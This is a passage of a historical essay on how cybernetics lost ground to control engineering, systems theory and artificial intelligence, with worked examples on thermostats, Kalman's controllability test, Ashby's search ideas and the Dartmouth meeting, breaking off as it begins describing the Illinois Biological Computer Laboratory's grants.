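An engineer would describe a heated room by how fast its temperature changes. Let T be the temperature of the room and O the temperature outside. Suppose the room loses 0.2 degrees an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than outside. Suppose also that the heater adds K degrees an hour for each degree by which the room is below its setting of 20. Then

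dT/dt = 0.2 (O − T) + K (20 − T)

where dT/dt is the rate of change in degrees an hour. The room settles where the two terms cancel, at T = (0.2 O + 20 K) / (0.2 + K). If it is 10 degrees outside and K is 0.8, that is 18 degrees. Raising K to 1.8 gives 19 degrees, and raising it to 3.8 gives 19.5. A stronger response also works faster. With K at 0.8, the room takes an hour to lose about 63 percent of any departure from its final temperature, but with K at 3.8 it takes fifteen minutes.

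A large K can make the temperature unstable if the heater responds late. Suppose the thermometer is slow, so the heater responds to the temperature of half an hour ago. With a large K, it then keeps heating hard after the room has become warm enough, and keeps its output low after the room has become too cold. For a half-hour delay, the temperature swings die away if K is below about 3.3 and grow if it is above, until the heater reaches the limits of its power. The engineer therefore has to keep K low enough for the temperature to settle, which leaves the room slightly cold.

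Factory engineers faced this problem every day. In papers of 1942 and 1943, J. G. Ziegler and Nichols showed how to choose a controller's settings from tests on the plant (Bennett, 1993, *Development of the PID controller*). In one of their methods, an operator strengthens the controller's response until the plant just keeps oscillating and then, for the simplest controller, halves it. For the room, this gives a K of about 1.6 and a temperature of about 18.9 degrees. A second term, which keeps increasing the heat while the room is too cold, can remove the remaining gap. A third, which responds to how fast the temperature is changing, reduces the swings. Several instrument companies sold three-term controllers after the war.

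A reader of Ashby would instead write a table of states. This one describes the room with K at 0.8 and no delay, in one-hour steps, with temperatures rounded to the nearest degree.

| Room now | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next hour, 10 degrees outside | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Next hour, 5 degrees outside | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

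Someone who has never studied calculus can see from the table that the room goes to 18 degrees in milder weather and to 17 in colder weather, whatever temperature it starts at. But the table covers only one heater and two outside temperatures, and a designer who wants to try another value of K has to write a new table. Including the delay takes only one small change to the equation, but it makes the table much larger. With a reading every ten minutes, the next temperature depends on the present one and on the one from half an hour ago, so a state has to include four successive readings. Nine possible temperatures then give 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 states.

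The law of requisite variety would not have helped the designer either. A heater that can deliver any amount of heat within a range has plenty of variety, but the delay limits it here. Ashby's tables are better for systems without quantities, such as the courtship of the stickleback, but engineers at aircraft companies seldom had to control such systems. Designers of telephone exchanges and computers did work with discrete states, but they were developing their own theory of switching circuits.

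Ashby knew that engineers would object to his use of the word "feedback". Under his definition, there is feedback between a pendulum's position and its momentum because each affects how the other changes. Engineers wanted to keep the word for connections that somebody had deliberately built. Ashby thought the exact definition was unimportant, which is reasonable for someone who wants to understand how systems behave in general, but an engineer has to know which connection he can alter.

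### Tsien, Kalman and the engineers' societies

One eminent engineer, the rocket scientist Tsien Hsue-shen (Qian Xuesen) of the California Institute of Technology, did adopt Wiener's word. He published *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954, while the American government suspected him of Communist sympathies and would not let him leave the country. He limited the subject to the parts of cybernetics that engineers could use directly to design controlled or guided systems. Most of the book covers servomechanisms, systems with delays, random inputs and noise filtering, and readers need a good deal of calculus to follow it.

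Near the end of his book, Tsien includes a chapter on ultrastability, the principle behind Ashby's homeostat. Ashby had published the principle in *Design for a Brain* (1952), so his best-known idea was in an engineering text two years before *An Introduction to Cybernetics* came out. Tsien went to China in 1955, and the engineers he left behind kept calling their subject control.

Military needs again drove the next large change in control theory. According to Bissell's *History of automatic control*, Cold War demand for missile control systems fueled the rapid development of state-space methods in both East and West. Bennett's *A brief history of automatic control* (1996) dates the classical period from 1935 to 1960 and the modern one from 1955, so Ashby's textbook appeared while control engineers were replacing their own methods.

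Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer working in Baltimore, was central to this work. In papers published around 1960 he described a linear system by two equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx

Here x is the state, a list of the numbers needed to predict what the system will do next. The inputs are u, the readings are y, and A, B and C are tables of constants. This is Ashby's idea of a state in a form that suits continuous quantities.

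Kalman then asked whether the inputs can bring the system from any state to any other, which he called controllability, and whether the readings are enough to work out the state, which he called observability. Take two rooms with a heater in the first and a wall between them. The heater's direct effect on the two temperatures is (1, 0), since it warms only the first room. Its indirect effect, through the heat that then leaves that room, is (−h, w), where h is the rate at which the first room loses heat and w the rate at which the wall passes heat to the second. By Kalman's test for a system with two variables, the engineer can steer both temperatures if neither pair is a multiple of the other, provided the heater can also cool. Here that means w must not be zero, so the wall must let some heat through. The test works just as well for twenty variables, where the answer is much harder to see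 without it.

Ashby had shown readers how to notice inaccessible states in the record of a black box. Kalman gave engineers a calculation for finding the equivalent defect in a linear system before they built it. In 1960 he also gave a new solution to Wiener's problem of prediction, now known as the Kalman filter. It suited digital computers because it updates its estimate with each new reading, and engineers on the Apollo program used it for navigation. Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, thus influenced control engineering, but through mathematics that engineers could use without the rest of his program.

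Control engineers who met in Heidelberg in 1956 agreed to form an international body, and in 1957 they founded the International Federation of Automatic Control in Paris. Its members were national organizations. Its first president, Harold Chestnut of General Electric, had co-written a textbook on servomechanisms. The federation held its first congress in Moscow in 1960, where Kalman presented his general theory.

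In the United States, the Institute of Radio Engineers formed a group on automatic control in 1954. The institute merged with its older rival in 1963 to form the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which added a Systems Science and Cybernetics Group in 1965. In the early 1970s that group joined one on man-machine systems to become the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, which still exists. Cybernetics thus gained a permanent place in a large professional body, but control engineers kept a separate society, and members of the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society could have careers in systems engineering without reading Ashby or Wiener.

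### Von Bertalanffy's larger scheme

Von Bertalanffy had begun from biology. An organism constantly takes in material and breaks it down, so its parts do not last the way a machine's do. He called anything that exchanges matter with its surroundings an open system. He was impressed that such systems often reach the same final condition from different starting points, a property he called equifinality. After the war he proposed a general system theory, a search for principles that hold for all kinds of systems.

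Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, describe Bertalanffy's relations with cybernetics as ambivalent. He admired it for making goal-seeking a respectable scientific subject, and in a 1951 paper he listed seven parallels between cybernetics and his own program, including their reach across disciplines and their interest in mutual interaction. In the same paper he argued that feedback is only a special case of system behavior, and concluded that "Cybernetics is part of a General System Theory."

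His argument depends on a distinction between primary regulation, which comes from the interaction of all the parts of a system, and secondary regulation, which comes from fixed arrangements such as a thermostat or a nervous reflex. He thought that the secondary kind develops out of the primary in both evolution and the growth of an individual. One can derive a machine from the general case by adding constraints, but not the general case from a machine. He concluded that dynamics was the broader theory.

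Suppose a cell takes in 18 units of some substance an hour and breaks it down at a rate of x units an hour, where x is the amount in the cell. Then dx/dt = 18 − x, and the amount settles at 18 units whatever it was at the start. The cell has no sensor or set point. Von Bertalanffy warned that a physiologist who described this as homeostasis would look for a mechanism that was not there.

But with K at 0.8 and 10 degrees outside, the equation for the heated room simplifies to the same one, dT/dt = 18 − T. The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen made this kind of objection in a 1969 review of von Bertalanffy's book *General System Theory*. He argued that feedback systems and dynamical systems both fall under the mathematics of stability and differ only in emphasis. In a revised edition, von Bertalanffy accepted that one description could sometimes be translated into the other, but he maintained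 that the physical difference was real. Both were right. If someone cuts the wire to the thermostat, the room stops regulating itself, whereas the cell has no such wire. A biologist needs to know this, but it does not show that one theory contains the other.

Von Bertalanffy was less convincing when he complained that cybernetics dealt only with closed systems. Drack and Pouvreau point out that he had confused two meanings of "closed". Ashby took cybernetics to study systems closed to information, by which he meant the organism and its environment together, and he said plainly that these systems are open to energy.

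Ashby thought von Bertalanffy's theory was not general enough. In a mid-1950s review of one of von Bertalanffy's books, he agreed that a general theory of systems was desirable but rejected von Bertalanffy's method of starting from natural science and looking for similarities. Ashby wanted to start from all conceivable systems and then narrow them down. He compared this to geometry, which once had to agree with physical space and had since become much richer. System theory, he wrote, should "forget about physics and chemistry until it is stronger." Von Bertalanffy answered in 1962 that the field had "no royal road" and that Ashby's machine with input left out systems that grow and differentiate, as embryos and societies do.

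An engineer had good reason to avoid this argument, because neither man's position would have changed the design of a heater. A biologist had more reason to care, but still needed von Bertalanffy to say which experiment would come out differently if dynamics, rather than feedback, was the broader theory.

### A society, a center and their neighbors

Von Bertalanffy, who founded general systems theory and regarded cybernetics as a branch of it, started the Society for General Systems Research with the economist Kenneth Boulding, the mathematician Anatol Rapoport and the physiologist Ralph Gerard. The society was formally established in 1956, eight years before the American Society for Cybernetics, and cyberneticians joined it. Ashby was its third president, from 1962 to 1964, and Stafford Beer and von Foerster held the office later. Drack and Pouvreau report a survey of systems researchers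 from the late 1970s in which about twice as many named Ashby as an influence as named von Bertalanffy, who came second.

The society's yearbook, *General Systems*, was based for many years at the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute, with Rapoport as editor. Umpleby and Dent (1999), in *The Origins and Purposes of Several Traditions in Systems Theory and Cybernetics*, attribute this location to the money available for mental health research in the 1950s. The institute persuaded funders that people who learned to think comprehensively about their interactions with one another and their surroundings would have better mental health, but this made work on a general theory of systems dependent on mental health funding.

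The institute's director, James G. Miller, a psychologist and physician, tried to give the general theory some content. In *Living Systems* (1978) he distinguished seven levels, from the cell through the organ, organism, group, corporation and nation to the supranational organization, and identified 19 critical subsystems at each level, which gives a grid of 133 boxes. According to Umpleby and Dent, the grid was particularly useful for forming hypotheses that apply at more than one level, and for several years the journal *Behavioral Science* indicated where each article belonged in it. Each article would still have needed reviewers who knew its particular subject.

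Others built systems fields around narrower problems. During the war, operations researchers had worked out the best size for an Atlantic convoy. A large convoy needed fewer destroyers for each freighter, but it traveled at the speed of its slowest ship and was harder to hide from submarines. After the war they took these methods into companies. In 1957, a year after Ashby's textbook appeared, C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff and E. Leonard Arnoff published what Umpleby and Dent call the first operations research textbook, and the field became well established in schools of engineering and management.

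Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had built one of the early digital computers, applied feedback to companies in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He showed that the delay in passing orders from shops to wholesalers to factories was enough to turn a disturbance such as Christmas shopping into a cycle of overproduction and cutbacks. A slow thermometer causes the same problem. A manager who understood it could smooth out production, and Forrester's group provided a programming language for simulating such systems. Ashby's exercise about a general and his signalers might have involved a similar problem, but no factory would pay a student to solve it.

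### Beer's and Pask's introductions

Two other British introductions to cybernetics came out within five years of Ashby's. Stafford Beer, who ran an operations research group in the steel industry, wrote *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) for managers. He classified systems as simple, complex or exceedingly complex, and as deterministic or probabilistic. A digital computer was complex and deterministic, while warehouse stock was complex and probabilistic and belonged to operations research. He assigned to cybernetics the exceedingly complex, probabilistic systems that regulate themselves, such as a brain, a company or an economy.

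Beer treated the black box, feedback and information theory as tools for dealing with such systems. He took a good deal from Ashby, but his choice of subject changed what a student would have to learn. Ashby's reader began with determinate machines, which Beer excluded from cybernetics almost by definition.

Gordon Pask, who designed machines that adapted to the people using them, published *An Approach to Cybernetics* in 1961. He compared the subject to applied mathematics, since both cut across the established sciences, and devoted chapters to learning, biological controllers, teaching machines, the evolution and reproduction of machines, and industry. One of his machines trained keyboard operators by giving them harder or easier exercises as their performance changed. The learner and the machine each had to respond to the other, and an observer studying them had to decide what to measure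 before he could describe any system. Ashby had also said that an observer defines a system by selecting its variables, but he treated this as a precaution to take before starting work, while Pask made it a large part of the subject.

A lecturer in 1961 could therefore have taught cybernetics as servomechanisms using Tsien, as tables and variety using Ashby, as the study of companies using Beer, or as the study of learning using Pask. All four books had "cybernetics" in their titles, and any of these courses would have covered feedback, but there was no agreed core. Students taught from Tsien could not have answered most of an examination based on Ashby, and students taught from Pask would have failed one based on Tsien.

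Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen, both committed to cybernetics, blamed its generality in *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1992). They wrote that cyberneticians stubbornly tried to build theories for every domain, while researchers in fields such as expert systems and pattern recognition worked on specific applications. Researchers in established disciplines, they added, might not recognize the general terms or might find no use for them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was harsher in his notebook *Cybernetics* (1996). He thought that cybernetics as a study of abstract machines turns into dynamics or the theory of computation, and that as a science of communication and control it adds little to what particular fields already know. In 2021 he admitted that he had overestimated how well those fields had absorbed the lessons of feedback.

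### Four traditions and eight assumptions

Umpleby sorts the original cyberneticians into four traditions:

| Founders | What their work became | Where it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing and John von Neumann | Computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Norbert Wiener | Control within electrical engineering | IEEE, including its Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society |
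| Warren McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system studied | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead | Cybernetics of social systems, including family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics; a group within the International Sociological Association |

In 1999, Umpleby and Dent had counted three traditions, leaving out Bateson and Mead. The list is a useful guide to which tradition people joined, but its second row makes control engineering seem to have grown out of Wiener's work, when Wiener had joined engineers already working on control. Ashby is also hard to place. The American Society for Cybernetics, which used Umpleby's scheme to sort papers for a 2014 conference, listed him beside Wiener under control systems, though he had written for biologists, presided over the systems theorists' society and taught in the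 Illinois laboratory whose work led to second-order cybernetics.

The traditions also came into conflict. In the early 1970s, the officers of the American Society for Cybernetics quarreled with the publisher of its *Journal of Cybernetics*, and the dispute went to arbitration. The publisher won and continued the journal without the society. It printed mainly engineering papers, while the society's members were turning toward biology and the social sciences. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, and the Illinois group attended meetings of the Society for General Systems Research instead.

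Umpleby thinks unity was impossible because there was "never agreement on fundamentals", and relies on the work of Eric Dent, a management scholar who took his doctorate at the same university where Umpleby taught. Dent argued that the systems fields had added eight assumptions to those of classical science:

1. Relationships matter as much as the things related.
2. One should study a system as a whole.
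3. Causes can run in a circle.
4. The environment affects the result.
5. People in a system can think and change what they do.
6. Some changes are impossible to predict.
7. The observer belongs in the description.
8. Order can arise from the interaction of the parts without a director.

Each field adopted its own combination of issues. An issue vital to one, such as the role of the observer, might not come up in another, so each developed its own methods and vocabulary. Dent (2005), in *Similarities and Differences among the Sub-fields of Cybernetics and Systems Theory*, claims only that these differences provide "some explanation" of why the fields developed separately.

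The evidence for the claim is thin. Solving for Pattern's *Eight dimensions of six systems traditions* (2012) explains that Dent and Umpleby judged each tradition by one representative book. For cybernetics they chose *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Ashby's textbook could easily have given a different result, since he built it around determinate machines and later called the idea of self-organization, taken strictly, self-contradictory.

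A commenter on the same page, who identified with engineers and software architects, objected that five of the eight assumptions were common sense to anyone who designs systems. Dent replied that his training as a computer scientist and his early work at IBM had taught him the opposite. Umpleby replied that one should compare scientific ideas with earlier literature, not with common sense. But some of the assumptions are old by that standard too. Maxwell, for example, analyzed a circular cause when he wrote about governors in 1868.

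Even if Dent described the differences correctly, they may have resulted from the separation rather than caused it. He and Umpleby wrote in 1999 that the founders came from different disciplines and worked on different problems. Someone aiming a gun will make different assumptions from someone treating a family. A field can also survive without agreeing on fundamentals. Churchman and Ackoff wanted operations research to make organizations more effective, while most of their colleagues practiced it as applied mathematics. They never settled the disagreement, but business schools kept hiring operations researchers.

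## Artificial intelligence takes the study of thinking machines

Control engineers and systems theorists had divided up the study of regulation, but cyberneticians could still claim the study of thinking machines, which had done much to make them famous. In 1950 Ray Solomonoff, a student at the University of Chicago, wrote to a girlfriend that cybernetics had been his main interest for four or five years. The word was then a common name for thinking machines, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Ray Solomonoff spent the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College, working on the same subject under a new name, artificial intelligence (AI).

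### McCarthy chooses a name

The name "artificial intelligence" came from John McCarthy, who moved to Dartmouth in 1955. He and Marvin Minsky, both young mathematicians, had spent the summer of 1952 in Claude Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories. Shannon and McCarthy then asked other scientists for papers on the theory of thinking machines and published them as *Automata Studies* (1956), with contributions from von Neumann, Minsky and Ashby. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title so as not to seem arrogant, and that many of the papers seemed pedestrian. McCarthy wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" when he named his own project.

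McCarthy hoped the Rockefeller Foundation would pay for a summer of joint work. In June 1955 he and Shannon discussed the project with Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, and suggested Ashby as one of the guests. McCarthy and Shannon then wrote the proposal with Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and dated it August 31. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955, reprinted 2006) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". It listed seven topics. Under the first, computers, they wrote that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, and that machine capacity mattered less. Under the third, "neuron nets", they credited McCulloch and Pitts, whose 1943 paper had helped to start cybernetics,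 but the proposal does not use the word "cybernetics".

In a mostly hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book by philosophers and sociologists, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics' concentration on analog feedback, which works through continuously varying quantities such as voltages, was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

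This is the best direct evidence that a founder of AI meant to leave cybernetics behind. But McCarthy was remembering a choice he had made 33 years earlier, and his 1987 account, written without consulting documents, mentioned only the flag and the modest title. Both accounts may be true. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) goes further, claiming that McCarthy and Minsky coined the term to oppose the neural networks of early cybernetics. That is hard to believe of Minsky, whose qualifications in the proposal were a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets and a doctoral thesis about them.

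### Ashby at Dartmouth

The organizers asked for $15,000 and the foundation gave them $7,500. Morison wrote that the field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and called the grant a modest gamble. The money came in December, when most of the people they wanted already had summer plans. The meeting ran from about June 18 to August 17, 1956, usually with three to eight people present. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for all of it. McCarthy suggested that everyone work on chess, but Minsky strongly opposed the idea, and Shannon was interested but doubted its relevance. The group never found a joint project.

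Ashby spoke on July 23 to an audience of four. One of them, Trenchard More, wrote in his notes that Ashby mentioned his new book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Ashby told them that a simple machine looks extraordinary when part of its mechanism is hidden, and then described the homeostat, his machine that changed its own connections at random until it became stable.

Ashby's listeners found two weaknesses in the homeostat. Ray Solomonoff noted that it had no memory of earlier solutions, so after learning to deal with situation A and then situation B, it took as long as before to deal with A again. Trenchard More noted that its solution time grew exponentially with the number of units. If each unit has an even chance of settling on any one trial, four units will all settle about once in 16 trials, but twenty will all settle only about once in a million. McCarthy thought that speeding up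 this kind of search was the only real problem. Solomonoff recorded that Ashby felt the same but had fewer ideas about it.

McCulloch attended the next day, and Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime collaborator, led a discussion in August. The split between people interested in the brain and people interested in computer programs took longer than that summer. Umpleby places it at Dartmouth, but both groups still went to the same large conferences in the early 1960s. Drawing on unpublished archives, Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, calls the relationships between the fields in the 1950s complex, which fits the Dartmouth guest list.

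### Two ways to find a proof

Ashby (1956) had given his own plan for an intelligent machine in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, his paper in *Automata Studies*. He argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. A child who doodles for long enough will write a true equation, and the child learns mathematics by ceasing to write false ones. A designer could therefore connect a source of random variation to a device that, like the homeostat, comes to rest only when the answer meets a stated condition.

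Ashby argued that a small selection can bring about a larger one, in answer to critics who said that a machine could select only what its designer had already selected. Suppose he wants a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. *Time* magazine described the idea in *Intelligence Amplifier*.

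At Dartmouth, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology presented a program called the Logic Theorist, which they had written with J. C. Shaw. It proved theorems from the *Principia Mathematica* of Whitehead and Russell. A small problem shows how it differed from Ashby's machine. A is true, and these ten rules are available:

| If this is true | A | A | B | C | D | D | E | F | H | J |
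|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| then so is this | B | D | C | G | E | F | H | K | L | G |

The task is to prove G from A in three steps. A machine built like the homeostat would pick three rules at random, check whether they lead from A to G, and pick again if they did not. Only one of the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible picks works, so the machine would need about a thousand tries on average.

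A program like the Logic Theorist can start from G and work backward. Two rules end in G, one starting from C and the other from J. No rule ends in J, so the program drops it. One rule ends in C and starts from B, and one ends in B and starts from A, which is already true. The program has checked all ten rules for each of G, J, C and B, making 40 comparisons. Newell, Shaw and Simon faced a harder problem, because formulas in logic contain variables and many rules can lead to the same conclusion. They added rules of thumb, or heuristics, for choosing which steps to try. These shortened the search, but the program could miss a proof that a random machine would eventually find.

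Ashby knew that blind search was hopeless, and he listed ways to shorten it. A relation between the parts of an answer rules out many combinations. In the small problem, each step has to start where the previous one ended, and only three chains of three rules starting from A satisfy this. Sometimes the parts can also be settled separately. With a thousand parts and a hundred possibilities for each, testing every combination takes 100 to the power of 1,000 trials, while settling one part at a time takes only 100,000. Ashby offered these as reasons to hope that search would be quick enough, and Newell, Shaw and Simon turned such reasons into instructions a computer could follow.

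Ashby's chess example shows the value of writing the program. He supposed that each side had ten men with about six moves each, and put the possibilities at each step at 6 to the power of 10, or about 60 million. On this basis, a machine that checked a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both sides. But this assumes that all ten men move at every turn, when a player moves only one. There are therefore about 60 possible moves a turn and 60 to the power of 4, or about 13 million, sequences, which the same machine could check in thirteen seconds. Ashby did say that his estimate was crude and too high, but someone writing a chess program would soon have found out by how much. Alex Bernstein of IBM, who also spoke at Dartmouth, was working on one. His team's finished program looked two moves ahead for each side by considering only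 seven plausible moves at each turn, which gives 2,401 sequences.

By about 1960 the programmers had several results that an outsider could check. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Herbert Gelernter of IBM had a program that proved theorems in school geometry, using a diagram to guide its reasoning as Minsky had suggested at Dartmouth. Arthur Samuel, also of IBM, had a checkers program that improved with experience and eventually played better than he did. Ashby had argued in 1952 that a machine could outplay its designer if it learned from its own experience.

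Ashby could still show the homeostat, which was a better model of an animal adapting to injury than any of these programs. But the only way to improve it was to build a larger one, which would have been slower. A student who wanted to improve a checkers program could change a few instructions and run it again. Ashby had meant his amplifier for social and economic problems. One of his examples, finding an organization of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, was not a problem anyone could assign to a student.

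### Laboratories, students and then a textbook

In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Jerome Wiesner, who ran its electronics laboratory, that they wanted to start an AI laboratory. McCarthy recalled an enthusiastic reception and credited the Dartmouth summer with making the idea familiar. In another account, he said they had asked for a room, a secretary, a keypunch and two programmers, and Wiesner had offered six graduate students as well. Newell and Simon were already established at Carnegie, and McCarthy soon moved to Stanford and set up a laboratory there.

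AI research received large sums in the 1960s from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). McCarthy gave much of the credit to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Around 1960, Licklider argued on an Air Force advisory board that the military was building huge command systems without funding the science behind them. ARPA offered him an office and a budget to run a program to fund that science, and he considered AI relevant to it. Licklider had been a guest at a Macy conference in 1950, so he also knew the cyberneticians.

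By most accounts, ARPA gave MIT about $2 million in 1963 to start Project MAC, which let many people share one large computer, and about $3 million a year afterward. Roughly a third went to the AI group, whose share of the first payment alone was nearly ninety times the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for Dartmouth. Cardon and colleagues, citing the sociologist James Fleck, report that the groups at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford received 75 percent of the money that ARPA and the Air Force granted for AI research between 1964 and 1974. These groups also had computers that few others could use.

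The money paid for students, and some of them became professors of AI. Edward Feigenbaum, who had trained under Newell and Simon and worked at Stanford, returned to Carnegie in 1967 and told them that chess and logic were toy problems. Newell and Simon were founders by Ben-David and Collins's test, because their students took up the same occupation and could criticize them as colleagues.

AI got its textbooks after this. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* in 1971, 15 years after the Dartmouth meeting, and Patrick Winston published *Artificial Intelligence* in 1977. Winston, who had taken his doctorate under Minsky and become director of the MIT laboratory, wrote for courses that already existed and used problems his own laboratory had worked on. Ashby's textbook appeared only eight years after Wiener had named cybernetics,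 before the field had a laboratory or a doctoral program that could supply readers.

### Neural networks leave and return

One line of cybernetic work continued within AI for some years. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the Perceptron between 1957 and 1961 with US Navy funding. He built one version that used 400 photoelectric cells as an eye, connected to artificial neurons. As the machine learned, electric motors turned dials that set how strongly each neuron affected the next.

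Minsky, who had worked on neural networks himself, published a book against this approach with Seymour Papert in 1969. Their best-known example is the exclusive or, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single neuron cannot compute this if it multiplies the inputs by weights v and w and fires when the total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so t cannot be less than zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so v and w must each exceed t. Then v + w is more than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are on, when it should not.

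A second layer solves the problem. One neuron detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third fires when the first does, unless the second stops it. But researchers had no good general method of training such layers. Rosenblatt died in 1971, funders stopped paying for neural network research, and the remaining work went on outside AI.

In 2018, Cardon and colleagues measured how the balance between neural and symbolic research had changed. From the Web of Science, a citation database, they collected 106,278 publications using search terms for neural networks, such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 using terms for research that represents knowledge as symbols, such as "expert system" and "lisp". For each period from 1935 to 2005, they compared how many of that period's publications each group cited, adjusting for the total number in the database.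 Neural research led in the early cybernetic years, symbolic research from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural research again after that. They also mapped the 100 authors cited most in publications mentioning AI, linking those who often appeared in the same reference lists. The map showed two camps, with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon in one and the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun in the other.

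These results are good evidence that the camps rarely used each other's work, but weaker evidence about the 1940s and 1950s. The method gives an old paper weight when later papers cite it, and papers on deep learning still cite McCulloch and Pitts as a starting point, which raises the neural line for 1943. The search terms also leave out "cybernetics", "feedback" and "homeostat". The study therefore tracks neural networks, which were only one part of cybernetics and barely appear in Ashby's textbook.

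Neural networks became famous again in 2012, when Hinton and two students beat the other entrants in an image recognition contest by about ten percentage points. The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, in a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, counts statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory as parts of Wiener's vision. He concludes that "it is Wiener's intellectual agenda that has come to dominate", under McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence".

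He has a good case. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, changes all the weights slightly and repeats. This is negative feedback, and it also depends on Ashby's 1956 point that when a result varies smoothly with its causes, one can often go straight toward the best setting without trying every combination. Ashby thought chess a misleading test for a mechanical brain because the value of a position jumps when a piece moves one square, while most natural problems are smoother.

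The return was only partial, though. Engineers usually fix the weights once training is over, so the finished network does not keep readjusting itself as the homeostat did. The procedure also runs as a program on a digital computer, where McCarthy had said the work should be done. The revival did not bring back cybernetics as an academic subject. Hinton, LeCun and Jordan held posts in departments of computer science and statistics, and trained students for those fields.

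### Did AI take the money?

In his 1994 book *Out of Control*, the writer Kevin Kelly gave three theories of why cybernetics died. The first was that AI took most of the government and university money, graduate students followed, and the rest of the subject withered. Scrivener (2003), in *What Ever Happened to Cybernetics?*, quotes the passage at length and largely agrees that cybernetics withered, but corrects Kelly's belief that no one had written a formal textbook of cybernetics in English. Scrivener cites Ashby's, which he had seen used with some success in a 1975 course at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

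Kelly gives no figures in that passage. A proper test would need records of the grants to both fields, the proposals that funders rejected, and the reasons for rejection. McCarthy complained in 1988 that historians of science were neglecting old proposals and the memoranda in which agencies justified their grants.

The available evidence supports a weaker claim. The Macy Foundation's conferences ended in 1953, before AI had a name. ARPA's money was new and did not come out of a budget for cybernetics, although cyberneticians might have won some of it if AI had not been there. McCarthy says that Licklider hardly consulted the scientific establishment, if at all, about how to spend it. Cyberneticians also had their own sponsors. The Navy paid for the Perceptron, government grants supported the cybernetics laboratory at the University of Illinois, and the National Science Foundation helped to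 start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. In *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems*, Pask (1961) thanked the Burroughs company, a maker of office machines and computers, for supporting his work on cognition. Kelly is probably right about the students, since graduate students in the 1960s could see which laboratories had computers and jobs to offer.

Both fields then lost support. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military-funded research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Umpleby says it cut off government funds for the Illinois laboratory. Grace Solomonoff says it also choked off civilian computer research. In the early 1970s ARPA ended a speech recognition program at Carnegie, the military stopped funding the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, and a critical report by the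 mathematician James Lighthill led to cuts in Britain. But AI now had professors with permanent posts, and its graduates could find work in computer science departments. Funding was still scarce when Winston published his textbook in 1977, and there were already classes to use it.

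## The Illinois laboratory: research without a degree program

The AI groups at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford trained graduate students who became professors of AI. Cybernetics had one American laboratory that might have done the same, the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois. It had plenty of Air Force money for about twelve years, and Ashby worked there for most of that time, but it never set up a degree in cybernetics.

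### Fifteen Air Force grants

Heinz von Foerster, who edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, came to Illinois in 1949 with McCulloch's help and ran a laboratory for electron tubes. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) describes him at that time as a technician and inventor rather than a scientist in the strict sense. Transistors were making tubes obsolete, and once the Macy meetings had ended, he wanted to continue their work. He spent a sabbatical studying neurophysiology with McCulloch at MIT and with Rosenblueth in Mexico, and opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) on January 1, 1958.

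The new laboratory belonged to the department of electrical engineering, but the department paid only a fraction of its costs. Even the secretary's salary had to come out of research money, according to Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*. Nearly everything else depended on 25 grants from outside the university:

| Sponsor | Grants | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
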